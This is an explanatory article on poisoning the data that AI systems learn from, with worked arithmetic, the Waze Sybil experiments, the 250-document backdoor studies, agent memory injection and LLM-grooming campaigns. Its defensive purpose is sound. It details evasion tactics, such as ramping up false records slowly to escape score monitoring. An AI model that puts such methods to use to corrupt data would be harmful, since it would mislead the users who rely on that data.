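# False records fed to learning systems: how the attack works, and when comparing independent data streams detects it

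## What record injection is

Record injection means adding false records to the data that an AI system learns from or consults, in order to change what the system learns or answers. Many systems take their data from outsiders (drivers' phones, shoppers' ratings, survey respondents, public web pages), so an attacker can submit false records the same way others submit real ones, without breaking into anything or changing any code. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives Google's word-prediction models as an example. Google trains them on data from Android phones, so a person with a few Android devices can add to the training data.

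Researchers usually discuss record injection under the broader term data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters. In one that NIST describes, researchers trained a filter on spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter then flagged more legitimate mail as spam.

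### Records, streams and learned models

A record is one item of data that a system learns from or consults, such as a sensor reading, a rating, a survey answer or a document. A stream is a continuing supply of records that reach the system by one route.

Suppose a navigation service needs to know the travel time on one road. Every day it receives a stream of 1,000 honest reports from phones. The true mean is 10 minutes, and the reports have a standard deviation of 2 minutes because some drivers are faster and some hit a red light. Roadside sensors also measure travel times on this road and send 400 readings a day through a separate channel, so their readings form a second stream.

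The service uses the records to train a model. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes most such models as functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions are close to the training records, and the trained model then makes predictions for new cases. The travel-time model has a single parameter, the predicted time. If the service measures closeness by squared error, the best-fitting value is the average of the reports, so the model predicts 10 minutes.

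Now an attacker adds 100 reports of 20 minutes each:

(1,000 × 10 + 100 × 20) / 1,100 = 10.91 minutes

The attacker's share, written ε, is the fraction of records the attacker controls, which here is 100 out of 1,100, or about 9.1%. Where the attacker controls whole streams, α is the fraction of streams they control. The error in the average is the share multiplied by the distance between the false value and the true mean, 0.091 × 10 = 0.91 minutes. The attacker needn't own 100 phones, because one computer may be able to pose as all of them. Many apparent contributors run by one actor are called Sybil identities.

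*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* uses D for the original training set and D<sub>p</sub> for the set of added points. The learner minimises the loss ℓ(D ∪ D<sub>p</sub>, f) when it should have minimised ℓ(D, f). The attack doesn't change the learning procedure, so an engineer who audits the navigation software will find that it correctly averages the reports it receives, even though some of them are false.

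### What injection is not

Honest error also puts wrong records into a dataset, often in larger numbers. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) puts the share of unintentionally wrong labels in some datasets as high as 30%, more than three times the attacker's share on the road. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes poisoning from dirty data by malicious intent. Intent matters mostly because it gives the errors a common direction. If 100 of the honest phones were each wrong by ten minutes, half of them too high and half too low, the average would still be 10. The attacker's 100 reports all shift the average in the same direction. But a bug in a popular phone app could do the same, and the resulting records might look exactly like an attacker's. A defender who finds a cluster of wrong records therefore still has to find out whether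 the errors were deliberate.

Altering or deleting stored records is a different attack from injection, and usually a harder one, because it requires access that ordinary contributors lack. NIST's definition of data poisoning covers both inserting training samples, which is injection, and modifying them. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) distinguishes the power to change a dataset, the power to withhold or delete it, and the power to "contribute", meaning to add data without being able to read the rest. In one of its examples, a dataset combines data from a source that the developer trusts with data from a source that an adversary controls. The adversary can poison the training without seeing the trusted data. Unlike alteration, injection leaves the honest records intact, so an operator with good provenance (a log of where each record came from, who wrote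 it and when it entered) can in principle separate them from the false ones.

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and deceive the finished model with a crafted input, which is called evasion. NIST mentions altered images of stop signs that a classifier read as speed-limit signs. Because evasion doesn't change the model's parameters, the model still handles everyone else's inputs correctly. After injection, which does change the parameters, the navigation service gives the wrong time even to drivers who send ordinary requests.

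The last related attack is prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the security foundation OWASP ranked it first among risks to applications of large language models for the third year running, and describes it as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That description also covers some false records. A narrower definition, limited to instructions, is more useful for defence. If a web page falsely reports a closed bridge, another source can contradict it. Hidden text on the same page that orders an AI assistant to send every driver down a side street is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so comparing it with other sources does not help. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, instead put poisoning in the same class as jailbreaks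 (inputs that get a model past its safety mechanisms), because in both, data act on a model.

### What the attacker may want

In the traffic case, the attacker raises the estimated travel time for a road, so everyone who asks gets a time that is too long. NIST's nearest category is availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs until it is of little use. That category fits only loosely, because an attacker who wants traffic to avoid a road needs an estimate that is wrong in one direction and still credible.

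An attacker may also aim to change one chosen answer and leave the rest alone. For example, a service with a richer model that predicts times by hour and junction might wrongly learn that one junction jams at eight in the morning, while its other predictions stay correct. NIST calls this targeted poisoning and describes it as notoriously hard to defend against.

The attacker may instead plant a backdoor, learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. BadNets demonstrated this early, in 2017. According to NIST, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class, and afterwards misclassified any image that carried it. Researchers have since planted backdoors in language models too. A backdoor requires more of the attacker than the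 other aims do, because someone must also put the trigger into the input once the model is in use. The model must also take an input that can contain a trigger, which a one-number travel-time model does not.

### Two meanings of "cross-validation"

People who suggest "cross-validation" as a defence against false records can mean either of two procedures. Cross-checking compares different streams' records of the same fact, for instance the phones' travel time with the sensors'. K-fold cross-validation is a statistical procedure that uses a single dataset. The analyst splits it into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part held out, and repeats until every part has been held out. This is a good way to find out whether a model has merely memorised its training records, but a poor way to check that the records are true.

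With ten parts, each holds 110 of the day's 1,100 phone reports. If the split is random, an average part contains 100 honest reports and 10 false ones, so the training portion and the held-out portion have the same attacker's share. The model trains on 990 reports and arrives at about 10.91 minutes. For any prediction c, the expected squared error on a held-out report is

(10/11) × [4 + (c − 10)²] + (1/11) × (c − 20)²

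where 4 is the variance of the honest reports. The table compares the learned value with the true one.

| Prediction | Mean squared error on held-out reports, false ones included | Mean squared error on honest reports only |
|---|---|---|
| 10.91 minutes (learned) | 11.90 | 4.83 |
| 10.00 minutes (true) | 12.73 | 4.00 |

K-fold cross-validation therefore ranks the false value above the true one. Only someone who already knows which reports are honest can compute the right-hand column, and that person doesn't need the test. According to Papernot and colleagues, the procedure of training and testing assumes that training data, test data and the cases met in deployment all come from one distribution. Injection breaks this assumption because the training and test data still resemble each other, but both differ from the cases met in deployment.

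Statisticians encountered a milder form of this problem, caused by outliers, long before attackers were a concern. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) notes that cross-validation was devised for independent observations from a single distribution, and that its classical form fails when there are outliers. Leung (2005) measured this failure in *Cross-validation in nonparametric regression with outliers*. He fitted smooth curves to 257 noisy points and chose how much to smooth by cross-validation, leaving out one point at a time. With clean noise, cross-validation came within 10% of the best setting in 33 of 100 trials. When a fifth of the noise came from a much wider distribution, it did so in 5 of 100.

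Leung's remedy was to discount extreme prediction errors. Scoring by absolute error restored the count to 38 out of 100, but his proof assumes noise that is symmetric about zero, and an attacker has no reason to make false records symmetric. In the road example, absolute error favours the median of the contaminated reports, which is about 10.25 minutes rather than 10 if the honest reports follow a normal curve. The median is a robust estimate, meaning that a minority of false records can move it only a limited distance. Its breakdown point, the smallest share of false records that can move it arbitrarily far, is about one half, whereas a single extreme enough report can move an average any distance.

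A robust estimate also leaves the test data contaminated. Werner (2024), in *Robust Statistics meets elicitability*, simulated a regression in which 5% of the errors came from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so large that the expected squared error does not exist. On test data with the same contamination, the true coefficients and the fitted ones looked about equally good, and at some points the true ones looked slightly worse. After an oracle that knew which test records were contaminated removed them, the true coefficients did better. Werner then refitted the model with a robust method, least trimmed squares, and got similar results. With his random contamination, the test results did not show which model was better. The attacker on the road does more damage, because there the worse model clearly scores better on the test.

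Although k-fold cross-validation selects the wrong answer, its score may still reveal the attack, because it rises to 11.90, about three times the 4.00 that the service would have recorded the day before. *Cross-validation for detecting label poisoning attacks* (Yasarathna, Munasinghe and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence on this effect. It reports that watching for significant changes in performance each time a system retrains detects label poisoning (false labels on training examples) in random forests, a common type of classifier. NIST likewise says that standard performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning, because the degradation is large.

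The score is therefore worth logging but not relying on, because the attacker can choose how much it changes. If the attacker sends 833 reports of 12 minutes instead of 100 reports of 20, the average is again 10.91, but the cross-validated error falls to about 3.17, lower than on a day without false reports. This takes about eight times as many reports. A patient attacker can avoid sending that many. Starting with two false reports of 20 minutes and adding two more each day raises the error by at most about 0.2 a day, roughly its ordinary daily variation, and reaches 100 reports in fifty days. If the attacker wants to change only one chosen answer, the score may not change at all. *MetaPoison* (2020) compared image classifiers trained on clean data with others trained on data containing 0.5% or 5% poison. Validation accuracy converged to about 80% in every case, and the curves were indistinguishable.

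A trusted reference, a set of records verified by a route that the attacker cannot reach, would repair the test. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) assume a small one and use it to set the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from following its training data too closely. The chosen penalty grew with the number of poisoned points, which dampened the attack. They think such a set is not uncommon in practice, since a developer can often vouch for a few sources. However, *Poison is Not Traceless* (2023) notes that clean data are often unavailable when the validation set and the training set have the same origin. Even a nearly clean set may not be enough, since *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that a single poisoned point in the supposedly clean set could nullify a state-of-the-art detector.

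### The claim to test

The remaining claim combines cross-checking with the hope that the problem will go away on its own. These two parts need separate treatment because they rest on different premises.

**Proposition 1: independent streams expose false records.** If phones and sensors both time the same road and an attacker can write only to the phones, the two streams will disagree. The gap between what a stream reports and what the other streams imply it should report is its residual; for the phones it is about 0.91 minutes if the sensors average 10. The proposition needs:

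- *Shared coverage.* The streams must report on the same fact. Sensors on a different road are no help.
- *Independence.* No single attacker can write to more than one of the streams, the streams do not copy one another, and they do not share their honest errors.
- *An honest majority or a trusted reference.* Something has to settle which side of a disagreement to believe.

**Proposition 2: false records wash out with time.** This is self-correction, the return of a learned belief to the truth through ordinary new records, with no one removing the false ones. It needs:

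- *An end to the injection.* The attacker stops, or loses the means to continue.
- *Continued honest observation.* New honest records about the same fact keep arriving, and the system keeps learning from them.

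## Finding out who can write records to the system

Both propositions depend on who can write to each stream, and how cheaply, so the defender's first job is to find that out.

### The access inventory

For each stream, the defender writes down:

- who can write to it
- what one record costs
- what one new contributor identity costs
- whether anyone checks the records before the system uses them
- how soon they take effect
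- who would gain from a changed belief

Records and identities need separate prices because many services limit how much one account may send. If each identity can send r records, then n false records cost roughly

F + n·c + (n/r)·d

where F is the one-off cost of gaining access, c the cost of a record and d the cost of an identity. A limit on reports per account lowers r, but this only hurts the attacker if identities cost something.

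The table applies this to the travel-time service. It adds one more stream, on the assumption that drivers can also report accidents and closures by hand. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) tested these kinds of access on Waze, Google's navigation app, and the first two columns follow its findings. The sensor column draws on *Building a Unified Data Falsification Threat Landscape for IoT/CPS Applications* (Bhattacharjee and Das).

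| | Phone travel times | Drivers' incident reports | Roadside sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Anyone with the app, or with a script that imitates it | The same people | Maintenance staff, suppliers, anyone who reaches a sensor or the unit that forwards its data |
| Cost of one record | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing once inside |
| Cost of one identity | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | A device to install or tamper with |
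| Check before use | None that catches a forged location | None, though other drivers can dispute a report later | Often only that a known device sent the reading |
| Time to effect | About 5 minutes | Minutes | The next update |
| Who gains | Residents who want less traffic, rival services | The same people | Insiders, criminals who want a street empty |

The inventory should state how hard it is to gain write access by the easiest route, which may not be the official one. Waze had begun asking new users for a text-message code, but Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could register through an older version of the app or use a disposable number. Their script opened 1,000 accounts in a day. At that rate, the attacker in the earlier example, who wanted 100 false reports, could open 100 accounts in under two and a half hours.

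F is higher for sensors, though it may not be much higher, so they may be less safe than they look. Bhattacharjee and Das cite a case in Puerto Rico in 2009 and 2010, when insiders and maintenance staff tampered with thousands of the electricity utility's smart meters. The tamperers' optical probe kit cost $400, or 20 cents per meter over 2,000 meters. Encryption doesn't help much when the device itself produces the false reading. The defender also has to list whatever sits between the sensors and the service, since someone who controls a roadside unit can alter the readings of every sensor that reports through it.

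Bhattacharjee and Das also point out that an attacker with the same budget can control a larger share of a smaller network. The 100 false reports made up 9.1% of the records on a road with 1,000 honest ones, but they would make up two thirds on a back road with 50. The table is therefore worth filling in for the quietest roads as well as the typical one.

### False traffic

Before Wang and colleagues, *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) demonstrated the attack on Waze with at most 15 emulated phones. Wang and colleagues intercepted the messages between the app and Waze's servers and wrote small programs that sent the same messages, which let one ordinary server run 1,000 virtual cars. They drove these at 15 mph along an empty Texas highway in the middle of the night. The false jam appeared on the map after 5 minutes and stayed for the whole hour. All 1,000 cars shared a single internet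 address, and Waze did nothing about it.

On an empty road one slow virtual car was enough. To see what would happen on a road with honest drivers, the team sent slow and fast virtual cars past the same spot and inferred how Waze combined their speeds. The formula that fitted was

speed = (v × larger group + average × smaller group) / all cars

where v is the speed of the larger group and the average is over all cars. With three cars at 10 mph and two at 30, the plain average is 18 mph, but the formula gives 13.2. If the fast cars are the majority instead, three to two, the average is 22 and the formula gives 26.8. So the rule protects honest drivers while they outnumber the attacker, and works against them once they don't. In a 50-minute test, three slow cars that came back every ten minutes kept a jam on the map against two fast ones.

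False accident reports on Waze also appeared on Google Maps within about two minutes, without verification, although false congestion did not. An inventory of who can write records to Google Maps would therefore have to include everyone who can write to Waze. The researchers took care to test when no real users were nearby, and they reported the problem to the Waze team. Waze later reduced the location data it collected and showed to other users, which made drivers harder to track, but Wang and colleagues still considered simulated devices an unsolved problem.

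In the best-known demonstration, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin in 2020, and CNN reported that Google Maps showed traffic jams on streets that looked empty. He had borrowed some of the phones and rented the rest. He published a video of the stunt and says that it rerouted cars. Google's reply did not dispute that it had worked. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports Weckert's account that the jam appeared only while the cart kept moving, and vanished if a single vehicle drove past at normal speed. One genuine record therefore outweighed 99 false ones. Wang and colleagues saw something very different on Waze, so a defender can't assume that two services with the same kind of data are equally easy to fool.

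Real-world attacks have been more modest. The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* describes Timothy Connor of Takoma Park, Maryland, whose street filled with drivers avoiding roadworks. Brasuell (2016), in *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods*, places the story in June 2016. Every rush hour, Connor reported a crash or a speed trap that wasn't there. He said this "didn't do much", and within two weeks his reports stopped appearing. Waze told the newspaper that it can detect when a user isn't moving, and that the next ten drivers will contradict a fake accident report.

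That probably works well against a man at home with one account. It works less well against Wang and colleagues' scripts, which sent a plausible series of changing positions. In their tests, two consecutive "not there" responses removed a false report, but the report stayed up if another of the attacker's accounts sent a "thanks" between the two. According to Waze's *Report traffic*, other drivers' reactions still determine how long a report stays up, and the company limits how often one user can report. The cost formula implies that such a limit protects less the less another account costs.

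### False ratings and page views

A shop or video site that recommends items learns from what its visitors rate, buy and click, so every visitor can write records to it. Some of these records take even less effort to fake than a review. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks*, from 2017, targeted the lists of items that other people who viewed an item also viewed. The attack needs only visits that link a popular item to the one the attacker wants to promote. The paper showed how to divide a limited number of fake visits among items for the greatest effect, and its attacks changed recommendations on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

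Fake profiles take more effort, because a detector may flag an account whose ratings look odd. AI agents are reducing that effort. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), one coordinating agent directed a group of others, which switched roles during the attack. With the same attack budget as earlier methods, the group promoted its target item more effectively, did less damage to the other recommendations, and made the tested detectors less effective. There is no sign yet that sellers use this system, but the result suggests that defenders should estimate the effort needed for a coordinated campaign as well as for a single fake account.

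A rating's effect also depends on when it arrives. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026), a simulation study, cites an experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor in which tiny changes to early ratings had large effects later. People who see a high score are more likely to choose the item, so some later honest ratings result from the false ones. The inventory for a rating system should therefore include newly listed items, which have few honest ratings to outweigh a false one.

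### Web pages

Developers of large models collect text and images from the open web, where anyone can publish. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied how attackers could exploit this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each person who uses the list downloads the images again. Many of the domains on these lists had expired. The team calculated that an attacker could have bought enough of them for $60 to control 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. They also described an attack on Wikipedia, in which someone who knows when the site will be copied makes a false edit just beforehand. Volunteers may revert the edit within minutes, but it remains in the copy. The team demonstrated the access without planting false data.

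Since then the attack has become easier in two ways. ExecutiveGov reports that researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in the language models they tested, regardless of the model's size. Many assistants also now search the web while they answer, so a false page can change an answer without entering any training set. It can do this as soon as a search engine finds it, rather than months later.

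The largest known real-world attempt is probably the Pravda network, a group of automated websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles in 2024 and found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's falsehoods in more than 33% of cases. Seven of the ten cited the network's articles directly.

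The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, argues that the Pravda network influences chatbots by design, rather than just by filling gaps in coverage. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories to manipulate language models, and it inferred this purpose from the network's huge output and from pages so awkward that few people would read them. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, relays stronger evidence of intent from a Bloomberg report on leaked documents. They describe reference sites built for AI developers to scrape, and a plan for more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. But these plans belong to the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian organisation, so they are weak evidence of what the people who run Pravda intend.

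Intent doesn't establish success, and estimates of success vary widely. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that LLM users in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. This figure is the product of several rough estimates, including one that uses Google searches to guess what people ask chatbots, so it could easily be far off. The German broadcaster NDR found much less influence in its own test, where chatbots cited the network in 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

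The largest of these tests also found few citations to Pravda. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. Only 1% of those hostile citations were to Pravda, and most were to overt state media and institutions. Exposure to hostile sources also didn't rise before the election, so the researchers mostly attribute the hostile citations to the way assistants retrieve sources.

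The evidence that gaps in coverage matter comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model repeated the claim in about 70% of its answers. Mistral presented it as true in 48% of those answers, and Claude in 28%. GDI chose the questions for this lack of coverage, so the rates don't apply to questions in general.

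Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile sources most often on well-documented topics. This seems to contradict GDI, but they counted citations in answers that were generally factual, whereas GDI counted repeated claims. An assistant may cite state media on many subjects and still repeat falsehoods mainly where it finds no better source. If so, both sides are partly right, because someone can flood the web on purpose and succeed mostly where coverage is thin. The inventory should therefore list the topics that few others write about. Blocking known sites may not be enough. Blocking the 191 on GDI's list removed nearly all of them from the search results without clearly changing how often answers agreed with the claims, though GDI compared only 34 pairs of answers.

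### Stored memory

Many AI assistants keep notes about a user for later conversations. Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, may also store past tasks as examples for new ones. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025), Dong and colleagues demonstrated an attack on agents whose users share one memory. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and a few queries, with no direct access to the memory. Some of the queries lead the agent to reason that one patient's records are stored under another patient's number, and the agent saves this as an example. When a different user later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve the example and look up the wrong person.

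Companies have already tried something similar. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding about 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The prompts told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The likely beneficiaries are ordinary businesses looking for customers. Microsoft found the prompts by examining links in email traffic. It counted attempts, so it is unclear how many assistants changed their advice. Each prompt is an instruction, but it leaves behind a false record that the user may not know is there.

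### What official guidance asks for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2e2025, covers the availability, targeted and backdoor attacks described earlier. It adds model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, for example by sending false updates to a model that many devices train together. The taxonomy also describes defences, but it is voluntary, as is the information sheet on AI data security that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners issued in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the sheet advises organisations to run quality controls and to verify the provenance of data when they collect it.

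The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15(5) requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A travel-time app for drivers is probably not high-risk, but a safety component in road-traffic management would be.

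The guidance closest to cross-checking is MITRE's *CWE-1293*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. It covers products that rely on one source of data and so can't detect when an attacker has compromised that source. A digital signature shows that nobody altered the data in transit, but the source may have been compromised before it returned the data. MITRE therefore recommends querying several sources and reporting any that give a minority answer as potentially compromised. If no answer has a majority or plurality, the system should report all the sources. It should query more independent sources when a wrong answer would have more serious consequences, and MITRE lists using non-independent sources as a separate mistake. If only phones and sensors timed a road, the travel-time service would have no majority when they disagreed, so under this rule it would have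 to report both.

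## Estimating how many false records do harm

If a system only computes an average, the defender can use simple arithmetic to work out how many false records an attacker needs to do harm. Nobody has a comparable formula for large language models, so for those the defender has to rely on experiments.

### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose a stream holds n honest records and an attacker adds m false ones, each of which differs from the true mean by d. The average spreads the extra md over n + m records:

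bias = md / (n + m) = εd

In the road example, 100 false reports that are each 10 minutes too high give 0.91 minutes, as before. If the false records differ from one another, d is their average distance from the truth.

A defender usually needs to run the formula backwards, starting from the smallest bias that does harm. That depends on what the system does with its estimate. Suppose the navigation service knows a side street that takes 10.5 minutes, and sends drivers there whenever the main road looks slower. A bias of just over half a minute then diverts everyone. To produce a bias of b, the attacker needs

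m = bn / (d − b)

| Honest reports a day | False reports needed, at 20 minutes each | False reports needed, at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 334 |
| 20,000 | 1,053 | 6,667 |

The number of false reports grows with the traffic, but the attacker's share is always b/d, which is 5% for the 20-minute reports and 25% for the 12-minute ones. So the effect on an average depends on the attacker's share, not on the number of false reports.

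Collecting more data doesn't reduce the bias if the attacker's share of the reports stays the same. With 1,000 honest reports, the random error of the average is typically about 0.06 minutes, and with 20,000 it is about 0.014, but the bias is half a minute in both cases. The larger dataset therefore gives the service a narrower confidence interval around the wrong value.

### Caps on values and weights

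The formula puts no limit on d, so a single report of 511 minutes would divert the traffic just as 53 reports of 20 minutes would. The service can limit d by capping the value of each record. If it treats every report above 14 minutes as 14, d is at most 4 and the attacker needs 143 reports.

The cap also changes honest reports. If these follow a normal curve, about 2% of them exceed 14 minutes, and the cap lowers their average by only about 0.02 minutes. But real travel times have a long upper tail. After a crash the road might take 40 minutes, and the cap would then hide a delay that drivers need to know about.

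Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analyse this trade-off for data with heavy tails. Suppose the fraction of honest records above a level u falls off as u<sup>−q</sup>, with q greater than 1. Applied to an average, their argument runs as follows:

- A cap at τ lowers the honest average by an amount proportional to τ<sup>−(q−1)</sup>.
- The same cap lets the attacker add an amount proportional to ετ.
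- The two errors balance when τ is proportional to ε<sup>−1/q</sup>, which leaves an error proportional to ε<sup>1−1/q</sup>.

If q is 2, the remaining error is proportional to the square root of ε, so cutting the attacker's share by a factor of 100 cuts the error only by a factor of 10. The best cap also depends on ε, which the defender doesn't know, so the cap will usually be somewhat too high or too low. The median doesn't require a cap.

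Capping each contributor's weight limits m instead of d. Suppose ten of the attacker's phones send ten false reports each, while every honest phone sends one. If the service first averages the reports from each phone, the 100 false reports count as 10, and the bias falls from 0.91 minutes to 0.10. The cap does nothing against 100 Sybil identities that send one report each. Giving new accounts a fifth of the normal weight would reduce the bias from those 100 accounts to 0.20 minutes, but honest newcomers would count for less too, and an attacker could open accounts early and let them age.

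### How one record can tilt a line

Most models calculate more than an average. Suppose the service fits a straight line that predicts travel time from the number of cars on the road. In the 1,000 honest records, the number of cars averages 20, with a standard deviation of 2, and each extra car adds half a minute to the travel time. The attacker adds one false record with 100 cars and a travel time of 10 minutes.

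For a single added record, the slope of a least-squares line changes by approximately

ue / (S + u²)

where u is the record's horizontal distance from the average, e is its vertical distance from the honest line, and S is the sum of the squared horizontal distances of the honest records. Here S is 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 and u is 80. The honest line implies 50 minutes for 100 cars, so e is −40. The slope therefore changes by about −0.31, from 0.50 to 0.19. With 30 cars on the road, the service now predicts about 12 minutes when the right answer is 15.

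An attacker who stuck to ordinary-looking records would need many more. If each listed 22 cars and a time 5 minutes below the line, the attacker would need about 163 to tilt the line this far. Statisticians call the extra pull of a distant point its leverage.

The false record's travel time is exactly average, so a cap on travel times would miss it. A cap on the number of cars would work much better. If the service treated any count above 26 as 26, the record would change the slope by less than 0.005. The defender needs to limit a model's inputs as well as the quantity it predicts, and the number of false records is a poor guide to the harm unless the defender knows what values those records can contain.

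### The 250-document result

Large language models are too complicated for this kind of analysis, so researchers train models on data with a known number of false documents and measure the effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran what was then the largest such experiment on pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The other models, all from the two smaller sizes, received either half or double that amount.

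The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models. To test for the backdoor, they gave each model 300 texts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of what it wrote next. A rise of more than 50 indicated clearly degraded text.

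The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the attacker's share was more than 20 times smaller in the largest model. If the attack had been on an average, the smaller share would have moved it about 20 times less.

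The team found the same pattern in further experiments. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

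Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the pretraining backdoors as simple and the behaviour as low-stakes. The fine-tuning experiments involved a more serious behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, but an attacker would need access to data that developers usually don't take from the open web. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, and further pretraining on clean data weakened the one they tracked. Anthropic also thinks attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, rather than by how many documents they could add.

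*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard it is to get false records into training data through comments on web pages. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the sampled pages. In a simulation, 72% of false comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to select training data. Together, these rates imply that an attempt would succeed on about 0.13% of pages, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. A defender should therefore distinguish the number of false records that attackers submit from the number that reach training.

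More complex behaviour seems to need more poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data, using a backdoor meant to make the finished agent run a harmful command. With 250 poisoned documents, the agents never ran the command at any of the three sizes. When poison made up 0.1% of the data and the trigger was of a kind that occurs in ordinary requests, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of prompts.

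The number of poisoned documents needed was also not clearly the same across model sizes. With a rarer trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of the time on the small, middle and large models. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains these rates, but each rate comes from a single training run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied a lot. Hu and colleagues therefore show that 250 documents is not a general threshold, but they don't show what determines the threshold for their harder task.

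The later experiments described here used models with at most 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether 250 documents would still be enough for a much larger model.

### When true and false statements compete

In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the clean data contained nothing about the trigger. But when an attacker wants to change what a model learns about a well-known fact, the clean data includes many honest documents that state the truth.

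Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied this situation in continual pretraining, where a developer updates a finished model with new text. They chose 52 established facts and paired each with a plausible false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. They then continued training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about these facts alone. The statements ranged in style from encyclopaedia entries to social media posts, and the team varied the fraction that gave the false answer.

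| False share of the statements | How often the models gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The remaining answers were not all correct. Typically 25–35% matched neither the true answer nor the false one, and this fraction changed little as the false share rose. False answers mostly replaced correct ones, and the models did not become more undecided.

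The table shows false statements as a share of all statements about these facts. They were a tiny fraction of the models' total training text, because the original pretraining used far more text than the update.

The experiment alone can't separate the effect of the share of false statements from the effect of their number. The team kept the length of training fixed, so a higher false share also meant more false statements and fewer true ones. A model that responded only to the number of false statements might have produced similar results.

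### Share or count

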